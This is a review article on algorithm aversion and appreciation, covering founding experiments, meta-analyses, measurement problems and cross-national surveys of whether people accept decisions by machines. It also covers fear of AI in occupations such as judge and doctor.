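# Cross-National Differences in Accepting Decisions by Machines Instead of People

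## Algorithm aversion, algorithm appreciation and how they are measured

Machines can now make many decisions that people used to make, such as reading a scan, ranking job applicants, assessing a benefit claim or recommending a sentence. Psychologists and economists have run experiments for decades on whether people accept this, and more recent surveys have asked the public in dozens of countries. Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human decision or human advice over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm does as well or better. Algorithm appreciation is giving more weight to the same advice when it is labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person. In this literature, an algorithm is any fixed procedure that turns data into a forecast or a decision, from a short formula to a modern AI system.

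In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that simple formulas beat human judges. A later review of 136 studies found the formulas about 10 percent more accurate on average. The experts Meehl had compared with formulas did not believe him, and for decades the idea that people distrust algorithms rested largely on anecdotes like this.

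### Three founding experiments

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies run at the University of Pennsylvania and online. In the first, 361 people acted as MBA admissions officers. They read a few facts about a real past applicant, such as test scores and essay quality, and predicted how that student had ranked among classmates. The researchers told them that a statistical model built from the records of hundreds of past students used the same facts.

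Participants were split into four groups for an unpaid practice stage. One group made 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each, another watched the model make 15, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then had ten paid forecasts and had to choose in advance whether to use their own estimates or the model's for all ten. Each forecast within five percentiles of the true result earned a dollar.

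The model outperformed the human forecasters in every study. Humans made 15 to 29 percent more error than the model in the MBA task, and 90 to 97 percent more when ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. Across the five studies, 741 participants saw both forecasters perform, and 83 percent of them saw the model do better. They were still among the least likely to bet on it.

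Confidence ratings explain much of this. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model perform. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts hardly changed, although their errors were larger than the model's. Unrealistic expectations may have added to the disappointment. In the largest study, with 1,036 people, the control group guessed that the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6 right.

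Four years later Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looked like the opposite. They measured how far advice moves a person's own estimate, with a quantity called Weight on Advice:

Weight on Advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 143 pounds, receives the advice "163" and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then all saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off his true weight. Half believed the advice came from other participants and half believed it came from an algorithm. They gave it an average weight of 0.30 when it was labelled as human and 0.45 when it was labelled as algorithmic. People also gave more weight to the algorithm when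 they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Both labels were truthful, because the "algorithm" averaged earlier participants' answers.

The team also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment for a prize. On average, they predicted aversion, but the experiment found appreciation.

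Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, asked people how much they would trust either a human expert or an algorithm with each of 26 tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending a romantic partner. On average, respondents trusted the human more in 77 percent of the tasks. They trusted algorithms less the more subjective a task seemed, that is, based on opinion or intuition instead of measurable facts.

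Castelo and colleagues also tested this on people who did not know they were in a study. They bought Facebook advertisements for financial or dating advice and varied whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), their summary for marketers, reports click rates of 1.8 percent for the human and 1.6 percent for the algorithm in finance, but 2.1 percent and 0.5 percent in dating. How subjective a task seemed depended partly on how it was presented. According to Boston University's 2020 summary, an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice drew more clicks when it added that studies favour quantifiable data for choosing a partner.

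### Why the results fit together

In the 2015 studies, people became averse to the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Control groups that had seen neither forecaster perform were, if anything, more confident in the model than in themselves. Later writers often cite the 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, but the control groups do not support that claim. Logg and colleagues also gave participants no feedback on accuracy, and those participants also leaned toward the algorithm.

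Results also depend on which human the algorithm is compared with. When Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without feedback, 88 percent of participants preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66 percent preferred it to their own. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore overconfidence in one's own judgment. Professional standing has a similar effect. Seventy American national security professionals, given the same forecasting questions as 301 online workers, discounted advice from every source and were less accurate than the online workers when algorithmic advice was available.

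The comparator probably also explains the sharpest apparent contradiction, which concerns romance. When predicting attraction, people gave more weight to an algorithm than to 48 strangers, but they avoided an algorithm when the alternative was a human dating adviser. A professional dating adviser is a stronger alternative than a crowd of anonymous survey-takers. The tasks also differ, since predicting a number on a 100-point scale feels more like a calculation than advising someone on whom to date.

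People are more likely to choose a human over an algorithm when the stakes are higher. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) told German students that an algorithm would succeed 70 percent of the time and a human expert 60 percent, and offered them four euros if the one they chose succeeded. Choosing the human lowered their expected earnings by 40 cents in every scenario. Students still chose the human more often when the scenario involved driving, MRI scans or criminal files than when it involved recipes, dating or the weather. Since the payoffs were identical, the difference must come from the imagined consequences.

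Two large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found that whether people prefer AI or humans depends on the context. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a decision tailored to the individual. The effect in those cases was 0.27 standard deviations in AI's favour, and in all others it was 0.50 against. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives forecasting a product's sales as an example of the favourable group and diagnosing skin cancer as an example outside it. Sorting the same studies by how analytical or emotional the task was, which is close to Castelo's distinction, did not identify any group of tasks where people reliably preferred AI. Results vary even within the favourable group.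 According to the supplement by Qin and colleagues, a new study there would probably find an effect between −0.14 and 0.67, so mild aversion would not be surprising.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle and colleagues, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a mild average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations, which shrank towards zero in the most recent years. This trend is a reason to consider the date of any older figure. The 2015 model was a statistical formula and the 2019 algorithm was an average of guesses, whereas respondents who hear "AI" now probably picture a chatbot.

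### Trust, fear, choice and use

Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that researchers used "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. These terms mean different things, and research on decisions by machines needs to separate four measures.

- Trust is a rating of how far a person would rely on the machine. A typical question: how much would you trust an algorithm to diagnose a disease, from 1 (no trust) to 100 (high trust)?
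- Fear is an emotional reaction to the prospect. How worried would you be if a computer program decided whether you got a job?
- Choice sets the machine against a person. Would you rather have a doctor or an AI system read your scan?
- Use is behaviour. In the past month, have you acted on medical advice from an AI system?

The four measures can easily give conflicting results, even for a single country. A patient who rates their trust in the machine at 70 and in the doctor at 85 has high trust in AI but would still choose the doctor. Someone who rates a local official at 20 and a computer at 30 trusts neither but would choose the computer. Use depends on what is available, and people sometimes have no choice, as when a bank uses an algorithm to score a loan application. Someone who fears a system may use it every day because their employer requires it.

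In the 2015 studies, participants' trust in the model did not always match their choices. Those who had watched the model rated their confidence in it about as high as their confidence in the human forecaster, but bet on the human most of the time. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that most people choose the model only when they are more confident in it than in the human.

Most of the evidence on public opinion consists of stated preferences, meaning what people say they would choose or accept. Nearly 60 percent of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed were surveys. Another 12 percent were survey experiments, in which respondents randomly receive different versions of a scenario, so differences in their answers can be traced to the wording. The scenarios are still hypothetical, however, and people's answers need not match their behaviour. Qin and colleagues found stronger algorithm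 appreciation in measures of attitudes than in measures of behaviour, and Zehnle and colleagues found that effects shrink as experiments come closer to real settings.

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) gave the same eight AI language models Castelo's trust ratings and a version of Dietvorst's bet in 2024. The models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but tended to bet on the algorithm, often when its record was plainly worse. Newer models, tested in January 2026, mostly did not show this inconsistency. Language models are poor stand-ins for the public, but here changing the question was enough to reverse the same respondents' answers.

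### Advice, hybrid decisions and full automation

How much authority a machine has is separate from how people feel about it. When a machine gives advice, a person forms a judgment and may consult the machine or ignore it. In a hybrid decision, the procedure always includes the algorithm's recommendation, but a human has the final say. Under full automation, the machine's output takes effect without a human deciding the individual case. Only full automation is delegation in the strict sense, because it hands over the decision itself.

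The founding experiments fall at different points on this scale. Weight on Advice measures how much people use advice, whereas the 2015 participants had to hand over all ten forecasts and could not overrule any of them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people in a forecasting game were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A poll finding support for "AI in the courts" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether respondents pictured a research tool, a recommendation to the judge or a sentence that no judge had seen.

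### Comparing countries

The original experiments drew mostly on American students and online workers. The wider literature is also unevenly spread across countries. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28 percent covered the United States and about 10 percent compared several countries. Comparing countries introduces errors that a single-country experiment avoids.

Sampling can distort comparisons between countries. Many multi-country surveys recruit from online panels, pools of volunteers who answer questionnaires for small payments. A panel can come close to representing the population where nearly everybody is online, but where much of the country is offline it reaches mainly educated city-dwellers, who may be more at ease with technology than their compatriots. A ranking that includes both kinds of country then compares the general public of one with the urban middle class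 of another.

Translation is harder to check. Words such as "trust", "fair" and "algorithm" have different connotations in different languages, and labels matter even within one language. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative reactions to robots and other embodied machines, whereas Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. Since two teams that pooled overlapping research disagree on the effect of a label, a translator's choice between "robot", "computer" and "AI" could plausibly change a national average.

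Response style is a person's habitual way of using rating scales, such as agreeing readily or choosing extremes, and it differs between countries. If people in two countries hold the same views, both might rate a human judge 5 and a machine judge 4 on a seven-point scale. But if one population tends to mark everything a point higher, it will give 6 and 5 and look more trusting of machines. Comparing the gap between the human and machine ratings, instead of the machine rating alone, removes this error because the gap is 1 in both countries. It does not correct for a tendency to choose extremes. If one population places its answers 50% further from the midpoint of 4, it will give 5.5 and 4, and its gap will be 1.5 even though its views are the same.

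An association between national averages need not hold between individuals. Qin and colleagues found stronger aversion in countries with high levels of education and internet use, but they took those figures from World Bank national statistics and did not measure them in the participants. The result therefore does not show that educated people or internet users are more averse. For example, imaginary country A could have 90 percent of people online, with 50 percent of those online and 60 percent of those offline rejecting a machine judge. Imaginary country B could have 30 percent online, with 20 percent of those online and 30 percent of those offline rejecting it. Overall, 51 percent would reject the machine in A and 27 percent in B. Aversion would be higher in the country with more internet use, even though in both countries people who are online would be less averse than people who are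 offline.

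## A choice between a human and an algorithm in six countries

Nationally representative samples make comparisons between countries less vulnerable to uneven sampling, and asking people to choose between a human and a machine, instead of rating them, reduces the effect of response style. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) used both methods in six countries for *On Preferring People to Algorithms*. They described ten decisions, most of which carried a serious risk, and asked respondents whether a human or an algorithm should make each one.

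People in different countries may use a rating scale differently, and a forced choice avoids this problem. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a multi-country survey, respondents chose between proposals for governing AI and also rated each proposal out of seven. Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did. The researchers thought this probably reflected response style, so they relied mainly on the choices.

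Kaiser and colleagues varied what people knew before choosing. Respondents in the baseline condition learned nothing about either option. Others read a brief description of the human's expertise, the data the algorithm used, or both.

A strong majority preferred the human in all six countries. Describing the human's expertise raised that majority by 3 percentage points, describing the algorithm's data cut it by 11, and giving both descriptions cut it by 8. The combined effect is the sum of the separate ones (3 − 11 = −8), so describing the human's expertise did not weaken the effect of describing the algorithm's data.

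An 11-point reduction can reverse a majority only if that majority starts below 61 percent. Kaiser and colleagues concluded that information alone has a "relatively modest" effect.

People may already assume that a doctor or a judge is an expert, so describing that expertise would add little. They know much less about the machine. In an older European survey by Grzymek and Puntschuh, nearly half the population did not know what algorithms are, so a sentence about the data may have partly explained what an algorithm is. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists several causes of aversion, including ignorance about why algorithms perform well, a desire for control, moral or emotional unease, and a belief that experts know things an algorithm cannot. If ignorance were the main cause, describing the data should have had a larger effect, but a couple of sentences may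 be too little to cure ignorance. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

The majority preference for humans is not necessarily a mistake. Sunstein and Gaffe distinguish cases where the algorithm is known to be better, where nobody knows, and where it is worse. Preferring the human is clearly an error only in the first. Respondents in the baseline condition did not know which option was more accurate, and a description of an algorithm's data does not show how accurate its past decisions were. Their choices therefore do not show algorithm aversion in the strict sense of rejecting a machine that does as well or better.

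### What good experience with algorithms shows

Prior experience was more strongly linked to people's choices than most other variables. People who had had good experiences with algorithms preferred a human until they read about the algorithm's data, and then they preferred the algorithm.

This does not prove that good experience makes people accept algorithms, because the researchers assigned the descriptions people read but not their past experiences. People who already like algorithms probably use them more and remember the results more favourably. A third factor could also produce both good experience and acceptance. For example, a bank's software favours borrowers with spotless credit records, so they get instant approval and have good reason to want the software to decide next time.

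Dietvorst and colleagues did assign experience at random in their experiments. People who watched a model make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, although it outperformed the human forecasters. This does not refute the link that Kaiser and colleagues found, because watching a model make errors differs from being satisfied with a service. But it does show that contact with an algorithm can make people more or less willing to rely on it. A direct test would give some people a well-functioning algorithmic service for several months, withhold it from others, and then ask both groups to choose between a human and an algorithm.

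### Why earlier groups were evenly divided

*Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, reported "highly preliminary" results from a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in diverse settings. Without further information, participants were about equally divided. Describing the algorithm's data shifted choices strongly towards the algorithm, as did describing both its data and the human's experience. Describing only the human's experience shifted choices moderately towards the human. At least a third of participants had a preference that brief information did not change. The published follow-up, *In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025), again reported an even split.

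Information shifted preferences in the same direction in both projects, so the disagreement is about people's initial preferences. The samples may explain it. Kaiser and colleagues used nationally representative samples, whereas the earlier findings describe only "tested groups". However, the only persistent demographic difference in the 2023 paper was that men liked algorithms more than women did. If age and education made little difference to people's choices, correcting the sample for them would not turn an even split into a strong majority. The samples are a more plausible explanation if the groups differed in something that demographic questions miss, such as familiarity with the technology.

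The scenarios also differed. The later ones mostly involved serious risks, and Filiz and colleagues had found that higher stakes make people more likely to choose the human.

Other experiments also show that the majority's preference can depend on the task, even when both options perform equally well. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, respondents chose between humans and algorithms whose performance figures came from the same distributions. They favored the human by 7.6 percentage points in a crime scenario (about 54 to 46) and by 4.3 points in a loan scenario (about 52 to 48). By contrast, participants in *Putting a human in the loop* knew that human and algorithmic recommendations were equally accurate on average, and they chose the algorithm's 66 percent of the time. That share rose by 7 points when they could adjust the recommendation. In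 *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), over 60 percent of participants also preferred an algorithm to decide how to redistribute money.

Serious scenarios are therefore a plausible reason for the strong majority that Kaiser and colleagues found, but the two projects differ in both sample and scenarios. Presenting the 2023 scenarios to the later national samples would separate the two explanations.

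### Price, accuracy, speed and defaults

*Worse Than Human?* (Bambauer and Risch, 2021), an American study that predates ChatGPT, measured how much practical advantages matter when people choose between a human and an algorithm. Over 4,000 respondents were each randomly given one of four scenarios: winning a coffee shop gift card, getting a bank loan, joining a clinical trial of a promising treatment, or facing a traffic fine of several hundred dollars. The survey then randomly assigned the decision to a human or an algorithm and described how the two compared on cost, speed, accuracy and use of private data. Respondents could keep the assigned decision-maker or switch to the other.

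Bambauer and Risch summarised the results in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* The table compares pairs of conditions by the share of people who chose the algorithm.

| Comparison | Share choosing the algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm assigned first, against human assigned first | 62% against 42% | 20 points |
| Algorithm offers a better price, against equal price | 61% against 43% | 18 points |
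| Gift card, against traffic fine | 56% against 44% | 12 points |
| Algorithm faster, against equal speed | 57% against 48% | 9 points |

The random first assignment made the largest difference, although it gave no information about which option was better. An institution that uses the algorithm by default and lets people ask for a human would therefore see more acceptance of the algorithm than one that does the reverse, even if nobody's opinion of algorithms changed. Kaiser and colleagues had people choose between the two options instead of deciding whether to leave an assigned decision-maker.

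Accuracy also mattered. When one option made many errors and the other made few, 74 percent chose the more accurate one. Among respondents who started with an error-prone human and could switch to an accurate algorithm, 72 percent switched. Bambauer and Risch nonetheless rank price above accuracy, partly based on a comparison between an algorithm with a high error rate and a human of unknown accuracy. In that comparison, 26 percent chose the algorithm at equal prices and 42 percent chose it when it offered a better price. The ranking is not obvious from these figures, since a clear gap in accuracy drew a larger majority than any price advantage did. Access to private information, such as credit reports, made no significant difference.

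Overall, people chose the algorithm 52.2 percent of the time, which Bambauer and Risch took as evidence against the view that the public distrusts machines. But that average includes many cases in which the algorithm was cheaper, faster or more accurate. When people did not know either error rate and everything else was equal, 65 percent chose the human. So did 60 percent when both options made few errors and 64 percent when both made many. These conditions are the closest match to the baseline of Kaiser and colleagues, in which a majority also chose the human.

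Higher stakes do not always make people more likely to choose the human. The algorithm's share was 58.4 percent for the bank loan, statistically indistinguishable from its share for the gift card, although the loan matters far more. One possible reason is that the traffic scenario involves deciding whether the respondent broke the law, and people may want to explain themselves to a person, but the survey did not test this. It also left out criminal sentencing and other grave decisions, so its range of scenarios is milder than the six-country study's.

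Knowing which way a human decision-maker is biased can change people's choices much more than a description of expertise does. In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, 369 people said whether a human or an AI should decide if they got a job, a loan or a university place, or kept their job. When the human was biased in their favour, 63 percent chose the human, compared with 19 percent when the human was biased against them. When they did not know which way the human leaned, 63 percent chose the AI. The direction of the bias made a difference of 44 points, while expertise added 3 points in the six countries. People seem to care more about how the decision is likely to turn out for them than about credentials.

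### Stakes and statistical knowledge in 20 countries

*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025), by Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues, compares more countries, but with thinner data. They recruited volunteers through social media in 20 countries, including Armenia, Cameroon, Japan and Vietnam, and analysed the 1,921 who gave complete answers. Their average age was 26.

Participants read 12 scenarios. Six had low stakes, such as an app that recommends restaurants or music. The other six had high stakes, such as software that supports court decisions, ranks CVs, controls a self-driving car's brakes or decides which patients get care first. For each scenario, participants rated how likely they were to trust the algorithm regularly and to recommend it, on a scale from 0 to 5. They never chose between the algorithm and a human, so the ratings do not show who would prefer a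 person. Participants also answered 14 questions on basic statistics.

Participants trusted the algorithms more when the stakes were low, and this gap was wider among people who knew more statistics. The fitted model predicts that someone who answered every statistics question correctly would rate the high-stakes algorithms about 0.6 points lower than someone who answered none correctly, but the low-stakes algorithms up to 0.6 points higher. The reported effect of stakes, 0.22 standard deviations, is the model's estimate for someone who got every question wrong. For someone who got half of them right, the estimated gap is 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is more than 0.6 standard deviations.

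Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues suggest that people who know statistics understand that a model with good average accuracy can still fail in an individual case. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it. The study did not randomly assign statistical knowledge or good experience, and statistical knowledge is probably related to education and occupation.

They did assign explanations at random, and these had almost no effect. Some scenarios included a sentence that named the algorithm's method, such as "clustering learning methods", and said its predictions were accurate. This sentence alone did not change trust. In the six-country study, describing the algorithm's data shifted choices by 11 points. The wording may explain the difference, since few people know what clustering is but most can judge whether the data seem relevant. The researchers suspected that their technical language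 had been too difficult.

The two research groups also found different results for gender. In the 20 countries, men were slightly less trusting than women, by about 0.1 standard deviations, whereas Sunstein and Reisch found that men liked algorithms more than women did. Neither result is a safe basis for a general claim about men and women.

### How much the country matters

The 20-country study has about 96 people per country, which is too few to rank countries. Even a random sample of 96 people would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, and these participants were volunteers from social media. Turkey has the highest estimate, 0.16 points above Armenia's, but its margin of error is about 0.3 points, so its true value could easily be below Armenia's.

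Trust was significantly lower in Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States than in Armenia, which served as the reference country only because the model needs one. Among 19 such comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result. Japan's result remains significant after a correction for this, but the British and American results do not.

The differences between countries would be small even if the estimates were exact. Japan, the lowest country, and Turkey, the highest, are 0.4 points apart on the five-point scale. Changing the stakes from high to low made about twice that difference for a person with moderate statistical knowledge. One extra point of self-rated familiarity with AI, data and algorithms, also measured from 0 to 5, was associated with 0.55 more points of trust.

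The six-country study supports the same conclusion about direction, since a majority chose the human in every country. In Bambauer and Risch's American data, changing the scenario from a gift card to a traffic fine moved the majority from the algorithm to the human. But the size of the majority could still differ greatly between countries. If 60 percent chose the human in one country and 85 percent in another, the 25-point difference would be more than twice the effect of any description Kaiser and colleagues tried.

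Magistro's survey of 17,000 people in 16 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, also found relatively consistent opinions on government use of algorithms. Such samples may understate how much countries differ, because wealthy democracies are alike in many ways, and young people who answer a questionnaire they found on social media are probably more alike than their countries are.

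## Which jobs people would give to AI in 20 and 35 countries

Two surveys, both larger than the 20-country study of trust, give a firmer comparison between countries and cover whole jobs instead of single decisions. *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues) measured fear of AI in six occupations among 500 people in each of 20 countries. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed whether 30,994 people in 35 countries would accept AI in four roles, from companion to doctor. Neither survey asked respondents to choose between a machine and a person.

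### Fear of AI in six occupations

Dong and colleagues picked occupations in which the prospect of AI had already caused controversy: doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist. A panel company recruited national samples that were representative by age and gender. The paper first appeared in 2024, and the journal received it in March of that year, so the answers were collected before then.

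Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good doctor, judge and so on should be. They then watched a one-minute video that explained AI with examples such as self-driving cars and the voice assistant Siri, and rated how much AI "at its full potential" could have the same traits. Finally, they rated how afraid they were of AI taking over each occupation, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely).

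Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at more than 64 points, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53. Fear of AI judges ranked first or second in all 20 countries, while fear of AI journalists ranked last or second to last in 17.

Samples of 500 people differ a little by chance. To measure how much, the researchers created 20 "synthetic countries", each made up of 500 ratings drawn at random from the whole pool regardless of nationality, and compared them with the 20 real ones. Depending on the occupation, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of average fear was between 1.0 and 4.2 for the synthetic countries and between 13.2 and 37.1 for the real ones. A typical real country was therefore about 4 to 6 points away from the average of all 20, which is far more than chance would produce but not a large distance on a 100-point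 scale.

This test cannot separate fear from response style, because differences in response style would also produce gaps larger than chance. The ranking of occupations within a country avoids this problem because the same people rated AI judges and AI journalists. The finding about judges is therefore more reliable than the finding about India.

The question also did not specify whether an AI judge would replace the human judge or advise one, so respondents may have differed in which they pictured. Dong and colleagues kept the descriptions short so that they would work for six jobs in 20 countries. They also warned that asking only about fear may have increased that fear.

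Participants also guessed how afraid most other people in their country were. Their guesses mostly followed their own fear, adjusted slightly upward. Between 51 percent (in China) and 64 percent (in Nigeria) of guesses were above the true national average. In South Korea and the United Kingdom, half the sample could earn a reward for accurate guesses, but this did not noticeably improve them.

### How the match score works

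Dong and colleagues expected people to fear AI in a job when AI seemed to lack the human traits the job requires. To test this, they calculated a match score for each participant and occupation, which counts the traits, out of eight, on which the participant rated AI's potential at least as high as the job's requirement.

The ratings below belong to an invented respondent.

| Trait | AI at its full potential | A good doctor should be | A good judge should be |
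|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 45 | 80 | 40 |
| Sincere | 60 | 90 | 85 |
| Tolerant | 75 | 80 | 70 |
| Fair | 80 | 85 | 100 |
| Competent | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Determined | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Intelligent | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| Imaginative | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| **Match score** | | **3** | **6** |

This respondent sees AI as competent, determined and intelligent enough to be a doctor, so AI scores 3 for that job. It scores 6 for judge because it also reaches the lower levels of warmth, tolerance and imagination that the respondent expects of a judge. The size of a shortfall does not affect the score. AI falls 5 points short of the fairness expected of a doctor and 35 points short of the warmth, and each counts as one missing trait.

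Across all participants, each additional matched trait was associated with about one point less fear. The model therefore predicts that this respondent fears an AI judge about 3 points less than an AI doctor.

In national averages, the match score accounted for 40 percent of the variation in fear, and the job requirements alone accounted for 28.5 percent. Ratings of AI's potential accounted for practically none. Participants rated AI only once rather than for each job, so those ratings could not have explained why people fear AI more in one job than in another. They did not explain differences between countries either, since people in countries with a higher opinion of AI's human qualities were no less afraid of it.

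### Why the same score explains 0.4 percent and 40 percent

The match score accounts for 0.4 percent of the variation between individual ratings of fear and 40 percent of the variation between 120 averages, one for each of the six occupations in each of the 20 countries.

Most of the variation between individuals is unrelated to jobs or countries. One person might answer 90 to every question about AI and another 10 because of differences in temperament, experience or use of the scale that the eight traits do not capture. Averaging 500 people's answers cancels most of these personal differences and leaves the differences between jobs and between countries, which the match score tracks much better.

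Averaging 500 people divides the variance between individuals by 500. The synthetic countries' averages had a variance of around 2, so the variance between individuals must be roughly 1,000, which means people typically score about 30 points from the mean. If the 120 averages have a variance of 30, a score that accounts for 40 percent of it accounts for 12 units, or 1.2 percent of the variance between individuals. The actual figure of 0.4 percent is lower, probably because individuals' trait ratings are erratic too, and averaging smooths both these and the fear ratings.

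The model can therefore help predict which jobs a country's population will fear giving to AI, but it is almost useless for predicting whether a particular person is afraid. So a health ministry that persuades a patient that AI can be sincere should expect that patient's fear to fall by only about a point, if the link is causal at all.

The 40 percent should also be discounted somewhat. The researchers preregistered the individual-level test, publishing the hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data, but labelled the country-level analysis exploratory. Some of the 40 percent also reflects differences between occupations that are the same in every country. If people everywhere demand more of doctors than of journalists, and also fear AI doctors more than AI journalists, the averages will fit the model even if the demands do not cause the fear. When the researchers gave each occupation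 its own baseline level of fear, the match score accounted for 15.2 percent.

A better match of traits did not go with less fear in China, Japan and Turkey, the three least fearful countries. Dong and colleagues put little weight on this, since a few exceptions among 20 countries are to be expected, but they allowed that matching traits may matter less where fear is already low.

### Why the model underestimates fear of AI judges

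People typically feared AI judges much more than their match scores predicted. Dong and colleagues concluded that factors outside the model largely drive this fear, but did not identify those factors.

One possible reason is that the score gives all eight traits the same weight. The invented respondent needs little warmth or imagination in a judge, so AI easily meets those requirements, and its shortfall in fairness lowers the score by only one point out of eight. A score of 6 would not much reassure someone who thinks a judge must above all be fair. The data are public, so others could test this by giving more weight to the traits that matter most in each job.

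The power that comes with a job is another likely factor. The traits describe what a judge should be like but leave out what a judge can do to people. The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace*, a summary of the study, suggests that people fear AI journalists least because they can decide for themselves what to make of a news story, whereas a verdict leaves them little choice. This fits the American survey in which fewer people accepted an algorithm for a traffic fine than for a gift card. A doctor falls somewhere in between, since patients can usually refuse a treatment or ask for a second opinion. The study included no questions about this, and experiments on AI judges that vary one feature of the trial at a time are better suited to finding the cause.

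### Wealth, law and culture

Dong and colleagues also compared countries' fear of AI with common national measures. They used gross domestic product, the rule of law, religiosity, an index of national AI capacity, how loosely a society enforces its norms and how easily its people form new relationships. They also used five of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores for national cultures, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. None of these measures correlated significantly with fear of AI in any of the six occupations.

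With only 20 countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate link, though a strong one is unlikely. The United States and India are far apart in income but both among the most fearful countries, and Japan and Turkey are both among the least fearful. The Max Planck Society names historical experience with technology, media stories and AI policy as possible reasons for the differences between countries, but the study did not measure any of them.

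### Four roles in 35 countries

Yankouskaya and colleagues used the 2023 wave of the Global Digital Wellbeing Survey, an online survey of adults in 35 countries. It ran from 26 July to 29 August, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers excluded 4,024 of the 35,018 respondents because they had completed less than half of the questionnaire.

Respondents rated four statements on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The table shows the average share who agreed somewhat or strongly, and the range across countries.

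| Role | Statement | Average | Lowest to highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Would use "an AI generated companion to support me in day-to-day tasks" | 75.7% | 50.8% to 89.2% |
| Mental-health advisor | Would use an AI service "such as a chatbot to talk through a minor mental health challenge" | 60.6% | 33.0% to 85.9% |
| Teacher | "I would let my child be taught by an AI generated school teacher" | 49.8% | 24.9% to 77.4% |
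| Doctor | "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor" | 45.3% | 25.6% to 71.3% |

The researchers got the same order from several statistical methods. The gap between teacher and doctor is small but larger than chance would explain.

The statement describes a "companion" that helps with day-to-day tasks, which sounds more like an assistant than a friend. Neuroscience News nevertheless reported that three quarters of people would use an AI chat tool "as a companion and a friend". If respondents had mostly pictured a friend, lonely people should have been more interested than others. But the model predicts that someone well above average in loneliness was only 0.2 percentage points more likely to agree than someone well below average. Yankouskaya and colleagues had expected loneliness to be the strongest predictor. They concluded that people had understood "companion" in different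 ways, which may have inflated the result.

The other statements are not equivalent either. Two are about what the respondent would use, and two are about what the respondent would let an AI do. The mental-health problem is explicitly minor, while the medical diagnosis could be of anything from a rash to cancer. A person who talks to a chatbot also still makes every decision. Only the teacher and doctor statements come close to strict delegation, and even after an AI doctor's diagnosis, a human might decide on the treatment. The order of the roles therefore reflects the stakes and how much authority the AI would get, as well as the role itself, and the first two would be enough to put the doctor last.

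The percentages are less certain than the order. *Psychological Needs and AI Delegation Across Four Social Domains*, a second paper by much of the same team, uses the same survey but groups the countries into nine cultural clusters. According to Dolan (2026), in *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion*, 32.9 percent of people in the Nordic cluster would use the AI companion. But the lowest figure for any country in the first paper is 50.8 percent, and a group's average cannot be lower than its lowest member. Similarly, 17.5 percent of the Nordic cluster would accept an AI teacher in the second paper, while the lowest figure for any country in the first is 24.9 percent. The two papers must have counted the answers differently, for example in how they treated incomplete questionnaires or "somewhat agree". Claims such as "three quarters of people would accept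 an AI companion" depend on these choices.

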